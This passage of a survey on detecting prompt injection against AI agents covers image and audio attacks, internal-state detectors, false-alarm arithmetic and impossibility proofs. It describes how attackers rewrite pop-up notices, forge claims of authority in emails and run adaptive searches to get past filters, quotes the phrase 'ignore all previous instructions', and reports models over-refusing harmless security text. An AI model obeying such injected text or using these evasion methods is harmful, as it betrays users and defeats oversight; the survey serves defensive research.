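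Chen and colleagues based the word "imperceptible" in their title on acoustic measurements and did not test it with listeners. They compared each altered recording with a version of the original that had a natural echo. The measurements therefore show that the altered recording is close to an ordinary one made in an echoing room, but a listener who knew the original might still hear a difference.

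The team also tried five defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warning the model and giving it examples of injections | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most aims |
| Asking the model whether its reply matched the user's request | 28% of attacks detected, 4% false alarms |
| Hiding part of the audio and comparing the model's outputs | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Distorting the audio and comparing the outputs | AUC below 0.6 |
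| Measuring how the model divides its attention between recording and request | 93% of attacks detected, 98% of alarms correct |

The last defence works well because the attack has to draw the model's attention to the recording. But when Chen and colleagues built recordings that drew less attention, the detection rate fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

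### Removing suspicious parts of an image

Checking the finished image is unreliable against pixel attacks. GPT-4o, for example, caught none of the imperceptible pixel changes in the WAInjectBench images. Some defences therefore examine what happens inside the model. *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious image depends on a small number of its patch vectors. When the researchers replaced a few neighbouring vectors with zeros, the attack usually still worked, but it failed when the zeroed vectors were at certain positions.

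Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), looks for those positions. It gives each patch vector eⱼ a score:

sⱼ = ‖ gradient of ‖h‖ with respect to eⱼ ‖

Here h is the model's internal state just before it produces the first token of its answer. The score measures how strongly a small change in one patch vector would affect the size of that state. GTM sets the highest-scoring 5% of patch vectors to zero, and the model answers from the rest. The method doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal.

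Zhang and colleagues tested GTM on three small open models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.5. One family of pixel attacks had average success rates of 91% to 99.6% without a defence and 0% to 1.6% with GTM. Another family tried to make the model output a set phrase, and GTM cut most of its success rates from 100% to between 0% and 5%. GTM did less well when the altered patch could move around the image. In one such setting, it cut the success rate from 48% to 14%.

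The defence raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds and hardly changed scores on ordinary image questions. DiffPure, an older method that reconstructs the whole image to remove hidden changes, stopped all the pixel injections but also garbled legitimate text, including prices on a menu.

GTM is weaker when the attacker's output begins with the same token as the model's normal answer, and 25% of such attacks still succeeded. An attacker who knew about GTM could word the output to do this, and Zhang and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. They also didn't test GTM on agents or picture puzzles. The results for pixel attacks don't carry over to puzzles, because a puzzle contains no disturbed pixels and its icons may be spread over many patches.

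### Detecting a conflict with the agent's rules

In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a different internal sign to detect attacks on agents restricted to a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about recipes. They found that when an injection makes a model break such a restriction, the model's internal state still reflects the conflict.

To find this signal, the developer runs about 30 pairs of requests through the model, each with one permitted and one forbidden request. The average difference between their internal states gives a vector v for each layer of the model. The detector then scores the internal state h of a new input by how far it extends in the direction of v:

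score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

If v is (3, 4), an input with the state (6, 8) scores 10, while one with the state (4, −3) scores 0. PVDetector combines the scores from several layers and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

In the main tests, which used typed attacks against the recipe agent, the detector missed at most 0.33% of any type of attack and raised false alarms on 0.3% to 2.7% of permitted requests. Its miss rate depended on the choice of request pairs. On the same agent, it missed up to 6% of one type of attack when the pairs came from other sources, and up to 27% when they were written for a travel-planning agent. Wang and colleagues also tested a simulated factory agent that was allowed to read data but not change it, which is closer to the problem of system-level commands. The detector missed none of the attacks on that agent and had a false alarm rate of 3.7%. It also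 caught typed attacks optimised to keep the score low, although this test covered only 50 requests.

The evidence on images is much narrower and comes from two tests. In one, the attack was typed and accompanied by a related picture. In the other, Wang and colleagues wrote the forbidden requests into images along with openly worded injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. PVDetector caught all of these on both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision, but an ordinary keyword filter with good OCR could probably have caught many of them too. Neither test included a picture puzzle or an optimised pixel pattern. The attacker was the user in both, so the tests are closer to jailbreaks than to planted instructions.

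PVDetector could in principle work on wordless attacks, because it examines the model's state after the model has processed the image. But the attack would still have to break a clear rule. A general computer-use agent, for example, may legitimately delete files for its user, so a planted deletion command wouldn't necessarily conflict with the agent's purpose. Both PVDetector and GTM also need access to the model's internal values, so most developers could use them only with open models.

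## False alarms and what an alarm is worth

A keyword filter also raises alarms on harmless text, as it did with sample (d), the manual page that explains a deletion command. Whether the filter is worth running depends on how often it does this and how often a correct alarm prevents harm.

### Dangerous words in harmless text

Attacks on AI models use many of the same words as ordinary computing. Programmers override settings, ignore warnings, delete old versions and execute scripts, so a screenshot of code or a page from a manual may contain several of the filter's keywords. Security articles are even harder to filter correctly, because they quote the attacks they warn about. A bulletin on prompt injection may well contain "ignore all previous instructions", and no rewording of that entry in the keyword list would let the filter distinguish the quotation from an attack.

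*PIDS-Bench* (2026) documents the overlap in a simple detector that gives each word a weight and calculates the probability of an attack from the total. Apart from very common words such as "the" and "you", the words that counted most towards an alarm included "disregard", "instructions", "system", "tool" and "hidden". The detector also gave high probabilities to two requests from people trying to prevent attacks. It gave 72% to a request to explain why an attack phrase is risky and 85% to a request to help write a system prompt that resists hijacking.

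Models trained to resist injections can also raise false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on harmless texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Models trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of the texts, including software documentation on ignoring differences in whitespace and on overriding a default time limit. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of general texts but 45% to 65% of those about security, even though their training had included security documentation labelled as safe.

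### Sentences with trigger words

The best-known test of this problem is NotInject, which Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built from the words that are typical of attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless texts and in a collection of attacks, then calculated the difference:

Δr(w) = rank of w in harmless texts − rank of w in attacks

A word that ranks 5,000th in harmless texts and 50th in attacks scores 4,950, the difference between the two ranks, and is a strong candidate for a trigger word. GPT-4o-mini and three human evaluators removed candidates that had little to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. People checked that none contained an injection.

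Four openly available guard models, including Meta's PromptGuard and ProtectAIv2, each raised false alarms on more than 40% of the sentences. When a user asked whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, ProtectAIv2 gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" and classified the question as an attack. The models had learned to associate certain words with attacks, so in these cases they worked much like a keyword list. An actual list of the 113 words would have done worse, flagging every sentence in the collection, because each was written to include at least one of them. This is a good reason to list phrases instead of single words.

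Li and Liu also trained their own guard, InjecGuard. They tested an early version on each token in its vocabulary separately to find those it classified as an attack. They then added 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens to the training data. The final model classified 87% of NotInject correctly.

These results are from 2024. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight newer guard models on the same sentences. The table shows the false alarm rate in percent, with 113 sentences in each column.

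| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| NemoGuard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| WildGuard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 |

The rates are far lower than in 2024, but the table doesn't show that injection detectors have improved, because the newer models do a different job. They look for harmful content, such as violence or hate speech, and should be less sensitive to words like "ignore" or "override". No model raised fewer false alarms on three trigger words than on one, which suggests that false alarms become more likely as trigger words are added, and a long page can contain many more than three.

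Guards for harmful content have their own trigger words. On a different collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard raised false alarms 23% of the time and LLaDA-Guard 12%. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed, is meant to avoid shortcuts by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text as a whole:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

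A positive score means the text is more probable among unsafe texts than among safe ones. Every word contributes to the score, so a single alarming word should count for less.

Trigger words can cause more false alarms in realistic requests than in isolated sentences. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, put words from NotInject into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, such as a travel assistant. PromptGuard flagged at least 99.7% of the requests to five of the assistants and 24% of those to the sixth, which answered programming questions. It also caught every attack, which is easy for a detector that flags nearly everything. GPT-4o flagged between 3% and 13% of the harmless requests, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote them.

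InjecGuard's results in the same study look wrong. With five of the assistants, it flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests and missed at least 98% of the attacks. Reversing its verdicts would give an almost perfect detector, so a mistake in the test seems more likely than such a consistent failure.

### Perfect extraction, ambiguous words

In *DIVA*, Song, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well OCR detects dangerous words in images. DIVA is a jailbreak against an unusual type of vision-language model that writes its answer by filling in masked words over many steps. The attacker moves the harmful part of a request from the typed text into an image, as a single word written over a picture, and slightly alters the image's pixels.

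The team ran EasyOCR, a text-recognition program, on images from five categories of harm, each with its own word ("beat", "steal", "spy", "overdose" and "gun"). It found the word in every image, and its output was identical before and after the pixel changes, so a keyword filter would have received the text it needed.

Song and colleagues conclude that a keyword list isn't a practical defence, because the words are ambiguous and would trigger many false alarms on harmless images. They didn't measure how many, but the argument is convincing for single words. "Beat" appears in recipes, "steal" in shop advertisements and "overdose" in medicine leaflets. The argument is weaker for longer phrases, which are rarer in harmless text but also easier for an attacker to reword. Listing longer phrases wouldn't help against this attack, because the image contains only one incriminating word. A defence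 would have to interpret that word together with the picture and the typed request.

### From one text to a whole page

Researchers usually report the false alarm rate per text or image, but a web page may contain many texts, and a single false alarm can block the whole page. In the WAInjectBench study, Liu and colleagues calculated this effect for forum comments and issue reports. Their combined text detector had a false alarm rate of 2.48% on these texts. There were 806 of them from 120 pages, an average of 6.717 per page.

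The probability that one harmless text passes is 1 − 0.0248, or 0.9752. If false alarms are independent of each other, the probability that all the texts on an average page pass is 0.9752 to the power of 6.717, or about 0.845. The rest is the false alarm rate per page:

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 = 0.155

A false-alarm rate of one text in 40 thus becomes almost one page in six, or 15.5%. This estimate assumes that false alarms are independent, but without that assumption the figure could rise only to 16.7%. A rate of 2.48% means 20 false alarms among the 806 texts, which could affect at most 20 of the 120 pages. If several fell on the same page, the true figure would be lower than 15.5%. For an agent that reads ten such pages during a task, the same calculation gives an 81% chance of at least one false alarm.

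No two of the combined detector's five members raised a false alarm on the same text, so its false alarm rate here is exactly the sum of theirs. Each new entry in a keyword list can likewise add false alarms. Liu and colleagues also tried requiring a majority of the five detectors to agree. This eliminated false alarms on all 2,707 harmless texts but reduced the average detection rate from 31% to 6%.

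The choice of harmless examples also matters. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that WAInjectBench has no matched pairs of the same page with and without an attack. A detector could therefore score well by picking up some other difference between the harmless pages and the pages with attacks, and do worse on the pages an agent actually visits.

### Alarms when attacks are rare

Even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if nearly all inputs are harmless. Suppose that one input in 1,000 contains an attack. This frequency is an assumption, and the real one will vary between applications. Suppose also that the filter has SnapGuard's detection rate of 66% and false alarm rate of 9%. Among 100,000 inputs:

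- 100 contain an attack, and the filter catches 66.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 8,991.
- The filter raises 9,057 alarms in total, of which 66, or about 0.7%, are real.

With f for the frequency of attacks, d for the detection rate and a for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

About 7% of alarms would be real if one input in 100 contained an attack, and fewer than 0.1% would be real if one in 10,000 did. At the assumed frequency of one in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one harmless input in 1,500, for half of the alarms to be real.

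A system that blocked every flagged input would reject 136 harmless inputs for each attack it stopped. Asking the user to confirm flagged inputs is less disruptive, but a user who has seen a hundred false alarms will probably approve the next flagged input without reading it.

The alarm is still somewhat informative, since it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.7%. A developer could use it to decide which inputs to send to a slower and more expensive check. If a second detector caught 90% of the flagged attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the flagged harmless inputs, about 59 real alarms and 90 false ones would remain, so 40% would be real. This assumes that the two detectors don't tend to wrongly flag the same harmless inputs, which is doubtful if both react to the same words.

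Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* describes the same difficulty in predicting which attacks fully succeed. Its data come from a public challenge in which people sent hostile emails to an assistant with defences. Only 0.81% of submissions achieved the attacker's whole aim in the first phase and 0.34% in the second, so a detector that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time.

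### Catches that prevent nothing

The email challenge also shows that most attacks can fail without any help from a keyword filter, and catching those prevents no harm. To estimate what a filter achieves, a developer therefore has to know how often each type of attack succeeds as well as how often the filter catches it. The number of successful attacks that remain is:

remaining success = Σ fᵢ × sᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)

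The sum runs over all attack types. For each type i, fᵢ is its frequency, sᵢ is its success rate without the filter, and dᵢ is the filter's detection rate. Within each type, the formula treats the filter as equally likely to catch attacks that would work and those that wouldn't.

In an example with invented figures, an agent receives 1,000 attacks. Most use well-known phrases that its model has learned to ignore, and the rest are harmless-looking notices.

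| Type of attack | Attacks | Success rate without filter | Detection rate | Caught | Successes without filter | Successes with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known phrases | 800 | 1% | 95% | 760 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Harmless-looking notices | 200 | 60% | 5% | 10 | 120 | 114 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 770 | 128 | 114.4 |

The filter catches 77% of the attacks but reduces successful ones by only 11%, from 128 to about 114. With the same detection rate, it would reduce successes by 77%, from 600 to 138, on a more susceptible model that followed the well-known phrases 60% of the time.

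The formula counts every success equally. If a deleted folder matters more than a misleading summary, the developer can multiply each term by how much harm that type of attack does. The frequencies can also change once attackers learn what the filter catches.

### Commands that models read but don't obey

How much an image filter can prevent therefore depends on how often models obey commands written in images. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu and colleagues asked six models a question about each of 191 documents, supplied once as typed text and once as page images. The documents contained planted commands to add a marker to the answer, change its format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, first for text and then for images.

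| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 5.0 | 71.7 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 → 0.0 | 72.1 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 → 47.3 | 97.9 → 59.8 | 30.6 → 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 → 4.5 | 61.6 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 0.0 |

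The models often ignored commands that they could read. In the copying test, GPT-5-nano copied about half of the commands to add a marker, and Gemini copied 91%. But on the same pages, GPT-5-nano obeyed none of these commands and Gemini obeyed 38%. Gemini obeyed every time when the user gave permission to follow the document's instruction, so it could read the commands.

OCR could probably have extracted most of these commands for a filter to match. On GPT-5-nano, catching them would have prevented almost no successful attacks. On Qwen3-VL-8B, catching a command to replace the answer would have prevented a successful attack in 77.96% of cases, compared with only 5% for a command to add a marker. A single overall detection rate doesn't show this difference, even for one model.

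The low figures come from commands that changed only the wording of an answer, and models may follow commands at a different rate when those commands call for an action. The figures also cover only one way of presenting each attack. When Liu and colleagues put the commands on separate pages and allowed up to eight attempts with different wordings, adding a marker worked almost as often in images as in text on Qwen.

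### Rendering text as a defence

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) describe Pictionary, a defence that relies on models being less likely to follow instructions in images than in typed text. It converts all untrusted text, such as a document or a tool's output, into an image before the model reads it, and leaves the user's request and the system prompt as text. When they gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one in an image, the models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, in which models mostly learn to follow instructions from typed text and learn to describe or answer questions about images.

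The researchers tested the defence on documents that contained a command to call a tool, and on AgentDojo, where the command arrived in a tool's output during a longer task. They first used seven fixed attack templates. For a harder test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, they pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who spent 144 hours looking for weaknesses. They counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked. The table shows the attack success rates in percent, first for text and then for images.

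| Model | Documents, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | Banking tasks, pooled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 83.3 → 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 77.8 → 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100.0 → 97.8 |

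Converting the documents into speech also made attacks succeed less often than they did with typed text. On GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of attacks succeeded as text but only 1.3% as speech. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%.

The second figure in each pair is the most that a keyword filter on images could prevent. A filter would have prevented no fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, because every fixed attack in an image failed without one. If a filter stopped half of the successful AgentDojo attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it would lower the attack success rate from about 49% to 25%. On the most resistant models, the attacks left for a filter to stop come from people who keep trying new wordings, and they are also the most likely to find one that isn't on the filter's list.

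Pictionary converts text into images, so it gives no protection against an attack that is already an image. It can also make precise work harder. When models received all tool outputs as images, GPT-5.4 mini solved 10 percentage points fewer software problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 9 points fewer, because one misread character can spoil an edit.

The reluctance may not last. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to operate computers through screenshots might unintentionally cause the same change.

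### How well current models resist

Some attackers can succeed with images much more often than these tests suggest. In the *Repeat-After-Me* experiments on extraction, images developed for the purpose made both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 call the attacker's chosen tool 47% of the time. A model's resistance, and therefore the value of sᵢ in the formula, depends on how much work the attacker has put in.

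Repeated attempts can also make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported in 2026, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

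Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no successful attack on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are a fair sample, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in resistance to planted instructions. These results cover prompt injection in general, so resistance to commands in images could be higher or lower.

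Anthropic has also compared browser agents with and without safeguards, using an adaptive automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards weren't simply keyword lists, but the same comparison works for any filter. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
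| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

On Opus 4.5, the older safeguards prevented only 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded, whereas the improved ones prevented more than 80%.

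## Attackers who rewrite their text to avoid the filter

SnapGuard's 66% detection rate and the WAInjectBench results come from fixed attacks, which nobody revised after seeing how a detector responded. A real attacker may be able to run an adaptive attack, which means finding out which defence a system uses, trying a text, and changing it if it doesn't get through.

A detection rate on fixed attacks is an average over a sample of texts, but an adaptive attacker needs only one text that passes. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks, and an attacker tries texts at random, with independent results. The chance that at least one of ten texts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty texts, it is about 92%. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

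A readable word list is particularly easy for attackers to learn. Developers like being able to trace every alarm to an entry, but an attacker with a copy of the list can do the same. *SnapGuard* prints its patterns in an appendix, so anyone can run the text check on their own computer before planting anything. If the list is secret, an attacker can still submit variations of a blocked text and see which ones pass. The same text always gets the same result, so what the attacker learns stays valid until the developer edits the list.

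### Ten rounds of rewriting

AdaptiveVPI, the collection of harmless-looking notices with hidden destinations, includes an adaptive test. Zhang and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-VL-8B rewrite each notice separately for each defence. The model received a plain description of how the defence worked, but not its code or weights. After each attempt it also received feedback, which for SnapGuard was the detection report and the measured values.

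The model could change only a few things:

- the notice's title (up to 8 words), text (up to 40 words) and button label (up to 3 words)
- the brightness of the website screenshot behind the notice
- the background of the page that the button opened, which could be plain or a screenshot of the website

A sign-in notice still had to be one after rewriting, and its button led to the same destination. The model could test at most ten versions, including the original, and stopped at the first success. Zhang and colleagues then ran the chosen page three more times and counted only those runs. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, first for the fixed notices and then for the rewritten ones.

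| Defence | Browser use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9 → 80.6 | 24.3 → 78.3 |
| WARD-2B | 87.0 → 92.0 | 91.5 → 96.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a detection prompt | 89.3 → 95.9 | 92.0 → 95.9 |
| Examples of cautious behaviour in the agent's prompt | 90.9 → 95.2 | 36.9 → 69.8 |
| Average of all defences tested (11 and 10) | 81.4 → 92.0 | 78.2 → 91.9 |

The averages of about 92% show less about the effect of rewriting than they seem to, because most of the defences had hardly reduced the fixed attacks either. Some of the increase was also unrelated to evasion. LLaVA-1.5 had never flagged the fixed notices, so rewriting them could not reduce detection, but the success rate still rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, presumably because the rewritten notices were more persuasive to the agent.

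SnapGuard had the largest increase, but much of it probably came from evading the image check, which had raised nearly all the alarms on the fixed notices. In one example, the detector flagged a plain page because its visual detail measured 2,349, below the threshold of 4,450. The next version used a website screenshot as the background and passed. In another example, a text cue triggered the alarm. The rewriting model had added an instruction about where to click that wasn't in the original notice. It then reworded the request, and the new version passed.

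Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the successful pages depended on a change of wording. The rise from 16% to 81% therefore shows how easily an attacker can get past the complete detector, but not how well its word patterns work alone.

The feedback was more detailed than many attackers would get. Someone with a copy of SnapGuard could see the same measurements, but a commercial filter may return only a refusal. However, ten attempts is a small number, and Zhang and colleagues note that the rates they report are not upper limits.

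### The same pages on other agents

An attacker may be unable to practise on the victim's own agent. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues took the rewritten pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs and tried them, unchanged, on agents built on two other models with the same defences. The table shows the average success rate in percent.

| Agent's model | Browser use | Computer use |
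|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the original target | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.1 | 92.2 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.7 | 83.9 |

The rates would have been lower if the test had included the pages that failed on Qwen. Even so, an attacker who has found a page that works on one agent has a good chance of succeeding with it on another.

Attacks on Gemma using pages rewritten to avoid SnapGuard succeeded in 91.3% of browser-use runs and 95.2% of computer-use runs, the same rates as with no defence on those pages. On Muse, SnapGuard changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is expected because the filter checks the page, not the agent. The experiment didn't test whether pages rewritten to avoid one filter would also pass another, so a developer's private keyword list might still catch pages rewritten to avoid a public one.

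All three agents used open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and the websites were local imitations made from screenshots. The success rates could be much lower on leading commercial agents, which resist injections better. A stronger agent would ignore more of the attacks that got through the filter, but it wouldn't make the filter harder to pass.

### Retraining the detector

An obvious fix is to train the detector on the attacks it missed. When Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B further on their attack pages, the success rate of those attacks fell to zero on both kinds of agent. They then tested the retrained detector on pop-ups with legitimate notices and no malicious destination. The table shows the false alarm rate (%) before and after retraining.

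| Harmless pop-ups | Browser use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Based on AdaptiveVPI | 1.1 → 76.7 | 1.1 → 38.9 |
| Based on VPI-Bench | 0.0 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 45.6 |

The retrained detector seems to have learned to treat any pop-up that asks the visitor to do something as a sign of attack. That rule catches every attack in the collection but also flags the genuine notices that the attacks imitate. The test used only the attacks' original wording, so it doesn't show whether ten more rounds of rewriting would defeat the retrained detector too.

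The problem is worse for a keyword list because it checks only words. If an attacker copies a genuine notice word for word, the list will either block both or allow both. Suppose attackers and honest websites use the same ten notices, all equally often. A list that matches four of them will have a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 40%, and each additional notice it matches will raise both by 10 points. To distinguish attacks from genuine notices, the developer needs information from outside the text, such as the button's destination.

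Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured a similar overlap in emails. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, for example under company policy. In the other, it made a neutral request, such as saying that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither version used typical attack phrases. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.43 on these emails and its successor had 0.59, so neither did much better than guessing.

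Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that, because a false claim of approval reads exactly like a true one, no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the defence can't check the claim. That is true of a filter that reads only the email, but not of a system that can look up the approval in a company's records. Such claims can also be very effective. An automated attacker that repeatedly revised the apparent circumstances of a request succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, compared with less than 1% for fixed attacks.

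### Twelve defences for typed text

Adaptive attacks have also defeated defences far more sophisticated than a word list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some added warnings or reminders to the prompt, some trained the model to resist, some filtered the input, and some relied on a secret the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

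Four of the defences were filters that use trained classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo. One language model wrote attack texts, and a second scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, and it used the more promising attempts to write new ones. The search allowed up to 800 attempts per case.

The table shows the attack success rate in percent for a fixed attack template and then for the adaptive search. It also shows the median number of attempts needed for the first success, excluding cases where the search never succeeded.

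| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempts | GPT-5 Mini | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 13 | 0 → 75 | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 30 | 0 → 81 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 21 | 0 → 75 | 45 |
| Google Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 22 | 0 → 56 | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 46 | 0 → 49 | 82 |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, but the adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of cases. A tester who used only the template would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard blocked every attack that used the fixed template, but some adaptive attacks got through. It still blocked more adaptive attacks than the other filters did, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter.

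Many of the successful texts in Nasr and colleagues' study looked like routine administrative notes and gave no sign of overriding the user's request. A list of typical attack phrases would probably have missed them, though the study didn't test one. According to Nasr and colleagues, the classifiers couldn't have flagged such texts out of context without many more false alarms. WARD-2B had the same difficulty with harmless pop-ups after retraining.

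People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence tried with both methods, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each combination independently while the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

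*TY=>0* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95% of its attack prompts against image generators passed a keyword filter, but the attack was a jailbreak, not a prompt injection.

### What a filter on wording can't guarantee

No list of phrases can cover every text that has the same effect on a model. Even a regular expression, which can match infinitely many texts, selects them by their characters, while an attacker can use any text that the model interprets in the intended way. A developer can keep broadening the patterns, but they will also match more and more harmless texts.

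In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about patterns, which a program can check, from rules about meaning. They apply Rice's theorem (1953) to rules about meaning. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Since a text can contain a program, no filter can correctly sort all texts by what they would make a computer do.

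Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, so it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore add an argument about model outputs of limited length. It assumes the model can encode its answer by any rule the user chooses, and the user can decode it. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in code. To block everything a user could decode into forbidden content, a filter that doesn't know the code has to block either every answer or none.

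That argument applies to a user trying to extract forbidden content. It doesn't establish a limit for filters on incoming text, which are the ones that matter for prompt injection. Glukhov and colleagues also mention accepting only inputs or outputs from a list approved in advance. This would be reliable but would rule out most of what people use language models for.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out which rules a filter can enforce without error. If a model can produce any text, a perfect filter on its output exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all programs that do something harmful when run does not. Any filter for a rule that fails the condition makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely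 many permitted texts.

A keyword filter can therefore enforce its list perfectly and still fail to do what the developer wrote the list for. But infinitely many mistakes can be rare in practice, because they may occur in texts that hardly anyone would write. Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, deal with filters on prompts. They prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request and hides it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The key is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time unless one knows a secret:

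key = r^(2^t) mod n

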